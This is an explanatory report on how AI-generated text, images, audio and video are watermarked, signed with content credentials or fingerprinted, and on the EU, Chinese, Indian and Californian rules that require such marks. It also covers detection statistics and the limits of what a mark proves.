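Each free word choice is weak evidence, like one toss of a coin that might be loaded. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* gives the example of describing a wombat as "stocky", a word Claude might well choose, but so might a person. Only hundreds of such choices together are convincing evidence.

The green-list score, z, grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the tokens are green, 50 tokens give a z of 2.1, which unmarked text would reach in about one passage in 60. At 200 tokens z is 4.2, and at 800 it is 8.5. For a 50-token reply to score 4.2, a developer would need 40 green tokens, or 80%, and could get them only by pushing the model harder towards words it would not otherwise have produced.

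That tradeoff helps explain why the EU's code of practice sets a minimum length of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor at the University of Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting, says that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major developers, according to press coverage summarised by Uuk. Detectors can still miss watermarks in texts of that length. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI found its own watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Those figures allow one false positive per 100 unmarked passages, far more than the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

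Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only if the model could have used different words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so a watermark can't affect the choice. Several pages of dates or chemical formulas may therefore contain little evidence of a watermark. OpenAI's detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics. Even in ordinary prose, grammar or meaning determines many of the words.

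Code has the same problem, because a program may stop working if one symbol changes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up a list of numbers, which a human and a model would write almost the same way. But programmers have some freedom in the comments they write for other people, and Anthropic says its watermark can apply there.

Proofreading leaves even less room for a watermark. If someone asks Claude to fix only the grammar in a 1,000-word essay and it changes 20 words, it has chosen only those 20, and the watermark would probably be too faint to detect. But when Claude translates a person's own article, it chooses every word, so the translation can be fully watermarked.

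### What the large developers now do

| Developer | Watermark | Text it applies to | Who can use a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Google's published code lets developers detect their own marks |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
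| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; optional for API customers anywhere | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026 to comply with the EU rules. It applies the mark worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. Raschka wondered why, since the watermark is added as the model writes and needs no retraining. A reader replied that Anthropic cannot know whether a text written in Ohio will end up in Germany. The concern is reasonable, though OpenAI chose to start with users in the EU.

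The watermark carries no information about the user. It is on by default, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that users cannot turn it off. By December, Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, listed 19 supported models, including several released long before the rules took effect. For six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are, probably because a watermark needs some randomness to replace.

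In August, Anthropic promised a detection tool "soon". The tool is now in a private preview, open only to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that have to check their own output. Anyone else can only register interest. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, pointed out on 20 November that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark.

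Outsiders have had trouble confirming that the watermark is even present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude to copy a string of digits after an opening phrase and then choose one of four words, such as different fruits. If a keyed watermark was present, changing the digits should have shifted the choices in a consistent way. The published version of the test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, a marked model. One possible reason, suggested by experiments on an open model, is that the watermark skips sequences that have already appeared, including those in the prompt, which would switch it off at the point being tested.

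A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable that was absent from two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused to answer 44% of the time, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, and one of them then showed a shift of the same size without any refusals. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but it isn't proof, because an open model without a watermark produced an equally large shift in another experiment.

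OpenAI held back its text watermark for longer. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had built a reliable watermark and debated it internally for about two years, and that it had been ready for release for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one insider told the paper, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. OpenAI said at the time that it was still considering the method while it researched alternatives.

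OpenAI announced a different method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It sorts tokens into groups, as the green list does, and chooses among them with random scores like Aaronson's. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that the method also keeps some ordinary randomness, under a fixed budget, so that the model repeats itself less, but this makes the signal fainter. OpenAI says textGrain still matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for the comparison.

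OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and does not reveal the user or the prompt. The company keeps the detector off the public web, citing missed watermarks and false positives. Meta and Microsoft have also signed the EU code.

### Does it make the writing worse?

Anthropic's announcement upset many users, and some cancelled their subscriptions. The writer John Gruber made the best-known complaint in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Gruber rejects any tool that gives up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Anthropic had invited that standard by saying without qualification that the watermark does not change the meaning, quality or readability of what Claude writes.

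Gruber's objection fits the green list well, because raising the probability of "grey" above what the model assigned it imposes an arbitrary preference on the text. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* says a large bonus for green words does degrade quality. The objection fits Aaronson's scheme much less well, because if the model was going to pick between "grey" and "overcast" at random, it is hard to see how using a different random number makes the sentence worse. Anthropic says Claude's watermark belongs to the same family as Aaronson's scheme and changes only the source of the randomness.

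Experiments on whether watermarks make a model's output worse have had mixed results. Anthropic says it saw no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests, and it also relies on Google's Gemini results. But Desyatirikov cites studies in which watermarks made models less useful for later tasks or worse at following instructions, and one in which they changed the models' safety-related behaviour. These studies show that some watermarks do harm, but they date from 2024 and 2025, before Claude had a watermark, so they did not test Claude's.

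Independent opinion mostly favours the developers. Tim Bray, a veteran software developer, investigated the method for *Text Watermarking* (2026) and was "mostly convinced that it works". Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa, another co-chair of the EU code, agrees with Bontcheva that the rules will not worsen AI writing, though both are defending their own work. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, describes a debate that soon turned to how to define or measure quality, and suspects that the laboratories' focus on code has already made their models' prose much worse.

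For everyday answers, then, any loss is probably too small for readers to notice. Nobody can show that it is zero, as Gruber demands, because any experiment can miss a small enough effect. A more useful test would have professional editors compare long passages from the same model with and without the watermark. Outsiders can't do this with Claude, because Anthropic offers no unmarked version of its current models. They could do it with OpenAI's models, because API customers can turn the watermark on and off.

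## How are AI-made images, audio, video and files marked?

Developers can mark images, sound and video with content credentials, watermarks or both. OpenAI uses both for images. A developer can also leave the file unchanged and keep a searchable record of what its model produced.

### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Meta, develops the standard for these signed records. Suppose an image generator has just made a picture of a flooded street.

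1. The generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as which tool made it and when. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls these statements assertions. One field records that AI made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, which would come out completely different if a single pixel changed, and adds it to the record.
3. It bundles the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with the company's private key.
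4. It adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is, and embeds the whole record in the file.

A checking program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It uses the public key in the certificate to test the signature, then checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers and that nobody has revoked the certificate. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.

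A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA does not promise that the scene is real. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. In September 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture that included an image from another source, if the user combined the two in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates.

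Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot copies only the pixels on the screen, so the new file lacks the original's record. A program that does not support C2PA may drop the record when it saves the file, or keep the record but change the pixels, so that the hash no longer matches. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also lists uploading, resizing and changing the file format as causes.

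Anthropic attaches credentials to supported files, including PNG and JPEG images, to show that Claude processed them. These credentials can also be easy to misread, because a photograph that Claude only converted to another format can have one even though AI did not create the scene.

### Hiding a signal in pixels or sound

A watermark survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. A simple scheme shows how pixels can hold a strong signal that nobody sees. Take a grey picture of a million pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255. A secret key generates a pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and software adds the pattern to the picture. The detector takes each pixel's brightness relative to the average, multiplies it by the matching +1 or −1, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the positive and negative results roughly cancel out. In a marked one, each pixel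 adds an extra 1, so the strength of the evidence is

signal ÷ typical chance fluctuation = *N* ÷ (σ√*N*) = √*N* ÷ σ

where *N* is the number of pixels and σ is how much brightness typically varies, assumed here to be 50. For a million pixels this comes to 20. The 200-token passage in the green-list example scored only 4.2 on the same kind of scale.

The watermark could also hold a message. Forty bits are enough to number a trillion images. The software would assign 25,000 scattered pixels to each bit, and add the pattern there for a 1 or subtract it for a 0. The strength for each bit is then only 3.2, but the detector would still read all 40 correctly about 97% of the time. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its area would reduce the strength to 10 for the whole watermark and 1.6 for each bit. The detector could still detect the watermark reliably, but it would misread about two of the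 40 bits. A stronger pattern would fix those errors but be easier to see. Every watermark involves this tradeoff between invisibility, capacity and robustness.

Resizing or rotating the picture defeats the simple scheme, because the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind trains two neural networks together to cope with such changes. An encoder adds the watermark, software alters the picture at random, for example by compressing it, and a decoder guesses whether the watermark is there. The decoder also has to judge altered pictures that never had one. Training adjusts both networks to

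minimise the average of *L*(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + *L*(*g*(*t*(*x*)), unmarked), while *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *t* the random alteration. *L* is the penalty for a wrong guess, and *d* measures how different the marked picture looks from the original. This difference must stay within the limit ε. A higher ε allows a more visible watermark that survives heavier alteration. After training, engineers set the decoder's threshold to give the false-positive rate they want.

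Gowal and colleagues found that quality was the hardest thing to measure. They consider automatic scores too unreliable to determine whether a watermark is invisible, so they rely on human judges. A watermark can be harder to hide in pictures with little structure, and they note that leaving certain pictures unmarked can make the system much better overall.

In DeepMind's tests, the version of SynthID it offers to partners detected 99.72% of marked images even under the harshest alterations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google was testing its own product, and it used common alterations such as compression, so the results don't measure how well the watermark would resist a skilled person trying to remove it.

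SynthID marks audio by making inaudible changes to its frequencies. PPC Land explains that SynthID marks a video frame by frame and treats the soundtrack separately. A checker can therefore find a watermark in ten seconds of the sound but none in the pictures, or in only half of a clip, as with the fake video of Prince Harry.

### Looking a file up in the provider's records

A company that runs an image generator could instead keep a fingerprint of every picture it produces. The fingerprint must stay nearly the same when somebody compresses or resizes the picture, so an ordinary hash, which changes whenever someone re-saves the file, would not work. One common method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right, which gives 64 bits. To check a picture, software calculates its 64 bits and searches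 the company's stored fingerprints for one that differs in at most a few bits.

The size of the store makes false matches a problem. If the bits were random, two unrelated codes would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons, so a search through 180 billion codes would find about 1,800 unrelated pictures. Using 256-bit codes and allowing up to 40 differences would make chance matches negligible. But codes from real pictures resemble each other more than random codes do, so a working system would need testing on real collections. Storage is a smaller problem, since 180 billion 256-bit codes take up less than six terabytes.

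Fingerprints do not affect quality, and nobody can strip them from a file. But a large crop changes the grid and therefore the code, and outsiders can check a picture only if the company lets them search its database. The media standards body IPTC reads the EU's code of practice as making fingerprints and logs optional (CEPIC, *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026).

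### One image, from generator to social platform

Watermarks and fingerprints can also help recover a lost credential. The signer keeps a copy in online storage, and a checker can use the watermark or fingerprint to find it. C2PA calls a credential that can be recovered this way a durable credential. The table below follows the flooded-street picture when all the methods are in use.

| What happens | Content credential | Watermark | Fingerprint |
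|---|---|---|---|
| The generator finishes the picture | Created and stored online | Added before the credential | Stored |
| A designer crops it slightly and adds a caption in a program that supports C2PA | Replaced by a new one that refers to the old | Probably survives | Probably still matches |
| A social platform shrinks and compresses it | Lost or broken, unless the platform signs a new one | Probably survives | Probably still matches |
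| A viewer takes a screenshot | Lost | Probably survives | Probably still matches |

The generator has to add the watermark before it calculates the hash, because changing the pixels afterward would make its own credential fail the check.

When the designer opens the picture, the editing program checks the generator's credential and lists the original as an "ingredient" of the new version. It then signs a new credential with a new hash. The exported file usually doesn't contain the original pixels, so a later checker can't verify the old hash and has to trust the editing program's record that it matched. If the designer had first cropped the picture in a program without C2PA, the history would not mention the crop, but the next program with C2PA would still sign the result.

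The platform could read the credential before compressing the picture and use it to label the post. A person who later finds only a screenshot can run it through a SynthID checker, which would identify the company whose tool made the picture. To learn more, the person would have to find the stored credential, using either an identifier in a watermark or a fingerprint match. That credential would describe the picture as generated and would leave out the designer's crop and caption unless the editing program had also stored a record.

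### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Google had marked over 10 billion items with SynthID by May 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. A year later, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported over 100 billion marked images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026, the number of marked images and videos had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

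That is an increase of about 570 million a day since May. Rijo cites a Google figure of one million verification requests a day, so people check roughly one item for every 570 that the system marks. Google's public totals may also overstate the number of separate items marked. Gowal and colleagues count individual video frames, and if Google's totals do too, an eight-second clip at 24 frames a second would add 192 to the count.

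OpenAI has attached content credentials to its images since 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Chawake (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* that Apple is also adding SynthID to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photos edited with AI. The iPhone itself has no function for reading the mark, according to WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026).

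Until October, people who wanted to check a file had to guess which company's tool to try, because Google's Gemini app recognised only Google's watermarks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's. Google has since opened a public portal that checks for SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The portal is especially useful for video, because OpenAI's own checker accepts only still images and audio, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. The portal's terms ban automated bulk checks, so platforms that want to scan every upload need a different service, which Google began offering to a group of partners in May.

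Camera makers, by contrast, use credentials to show that a picture came from a camera. Leica released the first camera with built-in credentials in 2023. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to add them to photos in its own camera app, and in May 2026 Google announced it would extend them to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Google also said Meta would start labelling camera-made pictures on Instagram, beginning with those from Pixel phones.

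### Open-weight models

SynthID marks a picture after the model has made it. Google chose this design so that one detector could cover all its models, including future ones. This works well when a company runs the model on its own servers, because users can't skip the marking step, but people who download an open-weight model can skip it. The code released in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator, added an invisible watermark that users could turn off by deleting one line. Nvidia uses SynthID on the hosted version of its Cosmos video models, but anyone can download the weights and run them without it. Many open-source models produce no marks at all, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*.

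Content credentials and fingerprints don't solve this problem. A developer can't include its private signing key with the model, because anyone who downloaded the model could then forge the developer's signature. It also can't store fingerprints of pictures it never sees.

Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the model's weights, so there is no separate watermarking step to delete. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) describes one way to do this. Many image models first create a compressed version of a picture, which a network called a decoder then turns into pixels. The researchers retrained the decoder so that every picture it produced contained the same 48-bit signature. If a checker requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to match, an unmarked picture would pass about once in three million tries. The method detected more than 90% of pictures cropped to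 a tenth of their size, with a false-positive rate below one in a million.

But anyone who has the weights can retrain them. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues removed the watermark by retraining the decoder on ordinary pictures, with little effect on image quality. A user could also replace the marked decoder with an unmarked one.

San Roman and colleagues tried to avoid that weakness in *Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024) by watermarking the recordings used to train a music model. The main part of the model learned to reproduce the watermark, so changing the decoder did not remove it. After the model was trained further, they could still detect more than 75% of its output, with one false positive per 1,000 unmarked recordings. This is the most promising of these results, but the method would still miss up to a quarter of the output, and a determined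 user could retrain the model specifically to remove the watermark.

Built-in watermarks would also complicate checking. Gowal and colleagues warn that if each model had its own watermark, a checker would have to run many detectors or train one that recognised them all. No new method can add a watermark to the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

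## Which laws require AI output to be marked?

The European Union, China, India and California all have laws that require AI output to be marked. Legislators have put that duty on companies that offer AI tools, on businesses that publish the output and, in some places, on platforms.

### Providers mark, deployers label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers. A provider is any person or organisation that offers an AI system in the EU under its own name, whether or not it charges and wherever it is based. Providers must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video, and make the output detectable as AI-made. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses such a system. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

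The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. A provider that adds marks but offers no way to detect them does not comply. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden watermark, because people must be able to notice a label without software.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. An AI video of someone who looks like a politician giving a speech is a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

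Makers of films, satire and other evidently creative works must still disclose deepfakes, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies can use their existing editorial procedures to qualify. A newspaper could therefore print an AI-written article without telling readers, although the text might still contain the developer's watermark.

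The law also limits what a mark may reveal. The European Commission says that marking concerns how content was made, and that providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark it. A watermark that encoded the user's account would be hard to reconcile with that guidance.

### What the EU rules leave out

Providers do not have to mark the results of standard editing or of changes that leave the meaning largely intact. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, transcribing a conversation, removing red-eye and colouring a black-and-white film. Translation is also exempt, so Anthropic goes further than the guidelines require when it watermarks Claude's translations. Providers must still mark summaries and substantial rewrites.

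The guidelines also exclude source code and comments integral to it, as well as image captions and messages that only machines read. Certain internal industrial documents are exempt if the company keeps them from outsiders. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes.

The exemption for private individuals leaves a much larger gap. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it, though the provider must still mark it. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from the activity. People who only pass on a deepfake are not deployers either. If the X account that reposted the San Francisco flood video did not make it, neither the account nor X would have had a duty under Article 50.

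The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and show them to users. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and it lists prominent labels on deceptive media as one possible measure.

Article 50 covers open-source systems but not their components. A company that offers an image-generating app must mark the pictures even if it gives away the software. A developer that publishes only the model's weights is not covered, though the Commission encourages it to build in a watermark. The duty then passes to whoever turns those weights into a product. If a hobbyist runs them at home, there may be nobody who has to mark the output.

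### Dates and fines

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) confirms that the EU had formally adopted this change by the end of July. The extension covered only the marking duty, so deployers had to label deepfakes from August.

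Nobody has to go back and mark content made before 2 August. But a deployer that generated text on a matter of public interest in July and published it in September had to label it, unless the editorial exception applied.

A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €300 billion could in theory be fined €9 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

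National authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises providers that build systems on their own general-purpose models, including the best-known chatbot makers. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can file a complaint.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) said in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* that the guidelines would become applicable only after formal adoption in every official language. By 5 November it had posted 23 of the 24 language versions on its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page, with Romanian missing. The Act applied despite the delay.

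### The code of practice

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it does not name a method. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the detail. Six independent experts led the drafting, with over 187 participants, and the Commission published the code on 10 June.

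Signatories must mark images, audio and video with both signed metadata, such as a content credential, and an invisible watermark. The same applies to text inside a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The drafters expect the 200-token minimum for text watermarks to fall as methods improve. Fingerprints and logs can supplement these marks but cannot replace them.

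**Detection.** Each signatory must offer a free way to check for its marks. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil-society groups always get free access. The public must be able to check images, audio and video that might reach them. For plain text, a company may restrict its detector to verified experts until the technology is more reliable, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Checking services must delete submitted content immediately after checking it.

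**Quality.** Signatories must test their marks on varied material and measure how often detection fails. Marks should survive ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots and paraphrasing, and signatories must test them against deliberate attacks. But the code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can report results from their own tests, so two companies with very different detection rates might both claim compliance. This flexibility gives signatories room to improve immature methods, but makes it hard to penalise them for weak watermarks.

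**Interoperability.** By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to check a file without trying every company's detector. They could adopt a common way to query detectors, publicly indicate which detector to use, or build a shared service. Google's portal, which already reads marks from several companies, resembles a shared service. Such a service would qualify only if it were open to every other signatory and worked with other detection tools.

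**Open-weight models.** The code encourages model developers to build watermarks into their models so that companies using those models can comply more easily. It does not require secure signing where a private key cannot be kept safe, for example when a model runs on a user's own computer. Signatories' terms of use must normally prohibit removing metadata, but for open-source models the documentation only has to advise against it.

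Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have judged the code adequate, so authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it and may consider this when setting fines. A company that hasn't signed must justify its own methods and may face more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The code will be reviewed at least every two years, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page.

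### Who signed

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). Since 56 had signed both, the total was 266, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models. The deployer signatories include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

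Amazon, Apple, xAI, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and the image-generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list. They may not have refused to sign, since the Commission names only the companies that signed, and others can still join. Companies that haven't signed may still be following the law. Apple, for example, is adding Google's SynthID watermark to its AI images. Meta did sign, although in July 2025 it publicly refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models.

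### China, India and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before Article 50. They require both visible labels and hidden marks. Under a companion standard, the height of label text on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, and an audio label can be the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code. The hidden mark goes in the file's metadata and records the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

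China requires much more of platforms than the EU does. Platforms in China must check posts for the hidden mark and label them according to what they find. If there is no mark but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. App stores must also ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling.

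A Chinese user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep information about that user for at least six months. These records identify people who might want to pass off AI content as real. The rules also ban maliciously removing, altering, forging or hiding a label, or giving others tools for doing so.

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026, effective 20 February. The changes cover realistic images, audio and video but not text. Services that create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the tool. They may not let users remove either. A 2025 draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules dropped that figure.

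Social networks with more than five million users in India must ask users whether the content they upload is AI-made, check the answers with technical tools and label what is AI-made. A company that does not comply can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine. Services must also warn users that unlawful AI content can lead to their identity being disclosed to a victim, where the law allows it.

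California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and covers images, audio and video. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure containing their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information found in the file.

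An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026, to match the EU. From 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, it requires makers of cameras and phones to let buyers add provenance data to what they record.

The amendment also restricts the hosting of open-weight models, which the EU rules do not. From 2027, a website that offers models for download may not knowingly host a generator that fails to add the required disclosures. This would push developers to include marking before they publish their weights, though users could still remove the marking step afterwards.

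| | EU | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers and professional users | Providers, platforms, app stores and users | Services that create or host content | Large providers; platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; device makers from 2028 |
| Is text covered? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Visible label | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Required in many settings | Required | Users can choose |
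| Does the mark have to identify the user? | No, and the guidelines advise against it | No, but providers log people who receive unlabelled copies | No, but services may have to reveal users to victims | No |
| Is removal banned? | Not by the Act; code signatories prohibit removing metadata | Yes, if malicious | Services may not allow it | Large platforms may not knowingly remove provenance data from 2027 |
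| Main penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalties under existing laws | Loss of protection from liability | $5,000 per violation per day |

If courts count a faulty system as one violation, California's penalty for a full year would be about $1.8 million, which is small for a large developer. The penalty would be severe if courts counted every unmarked image as a separate violation.

### Washington and state AI laws

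California's Act has federal opponents. A proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

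The order did not suspend California's Act, because a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation could displace it. Developers that serve Europe would still have to mark their output there. They might find it simpler to mark it everywhere, as Anthropic already does with text.

### Early compliance

The EU rules have so far affected text most clearly, because Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text watermarks within about two months of the August deadline. The effect on images is harder to isolate, since Google and OpenAI were already marking images. YouTube also began labelling AI videos automatically before the rules took effect, according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026).

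A company's signature on the code or announcement does not prove that its marks can be detected. Before the start date, experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. European authorities have also had little time to act, since the transition for older systems ended only on 2 December. The code gives researchers free access to signatories' detectors, which should let them test the detectors on a large sample of output without relying on the companies' own figures.

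China has had longer to enforce its rules. In February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced action against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures are evidence that the regulator is enforcing the rules, but they can't be used to work out how many people comply without an estimate of how much unlabelled content remained online.

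## What does a mark prove, and does marking reduce misuse?

A detected mark shows that a particular AI system probably helped make a piece of content. It does not show who used the system or whether that person meant to deceive anyone. A missing mark shows almost nothing, because the content could have come from a system that adds no marks or lost its mark since.

Even a correct detection doesn't prove who wrote the text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Someone can also change the text afterwards, for example by adding "not" to a sentence, which reverses its meaning but leaves the watermark in the document. A watermark that survives more editing is therefore better for finding AI text, but it is weaker evidence of exactly what the AI wrote.

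Finding no watermark is only weak evidence that AI didn't write a text. Suppose AI wrote 300,000 of a million texts, and 100,000 of those came from a system whose watermark the checker can read. If the detector finds 90% of marked texts and wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000, it will leave 909,100 texts unflagged, and AI wrote about 209,800 of them. The chance that AI wrote a given text therefore falls only from 30% to 23% when the detector finds no mark.

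The same is true of files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a content credential as evidence but draws no conclusion from its absence.

### How often is a flag right?

With the same detector, the share of flags that are right depends on how many of the texts have the watermark.

| In a million texts | If 10% are marked | If 0.1% are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked texts | 100,000 | 1,000 |
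| Marked texts flagged | 90,000 | 900 |
| Unmarked texts flagged by mistake | 900 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 47% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, marked texts are so rare that even a tiny error rate on unmarked texts produces more false flags than correct ones.

The detection threshold matters just as much. If the detector found 90% of marked texts and wrongly flagged one in 100 unmarked texts, as in OpenAI's published tests, its flags would be right 91% of the time in the first case and only 8% in the second. A threshold that wrongly flagged only three in 100,000 would raise the second figure to 97% if the detector still found 90% of marked texts, but a stricter threshold also misses more of them.

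If a school checks 5,000 essays and 500 of them have the watermark, a detector like the one in the table would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag four or five. If only five have it, about half the flags would be wrong. The detector might also correctly flag an essay that a pupil wrote in Polish and had Claude translate, which the school may allow. A flag is a good reason for a teacher to ask about drafts, but it does not prove cheating.

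A court usually has one disputed document, and the chance that a flag on it is correct depends on how the document was found. When this detector flags a text, the odds that the text is marked rise by a factor of 900 (90% divided by 0.1%). If other evidence already made it as likely as not that the suspect used the system, the flag would raise the probability to 99.9%. But if investigators found the document by scanning a million texts of which 1,000 were marked, the probability would be 47%. In that case, a lawyer who told the jury that there was only a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake would be misleading them, because the chance would be 53%.

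Courts also have to consider pictures with no AI mark, and a judge should not treat one as genuine just because a checker found no sign of AI. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) lists counterfeit evidence among the harms of synthetic media.

### Removal and forgery

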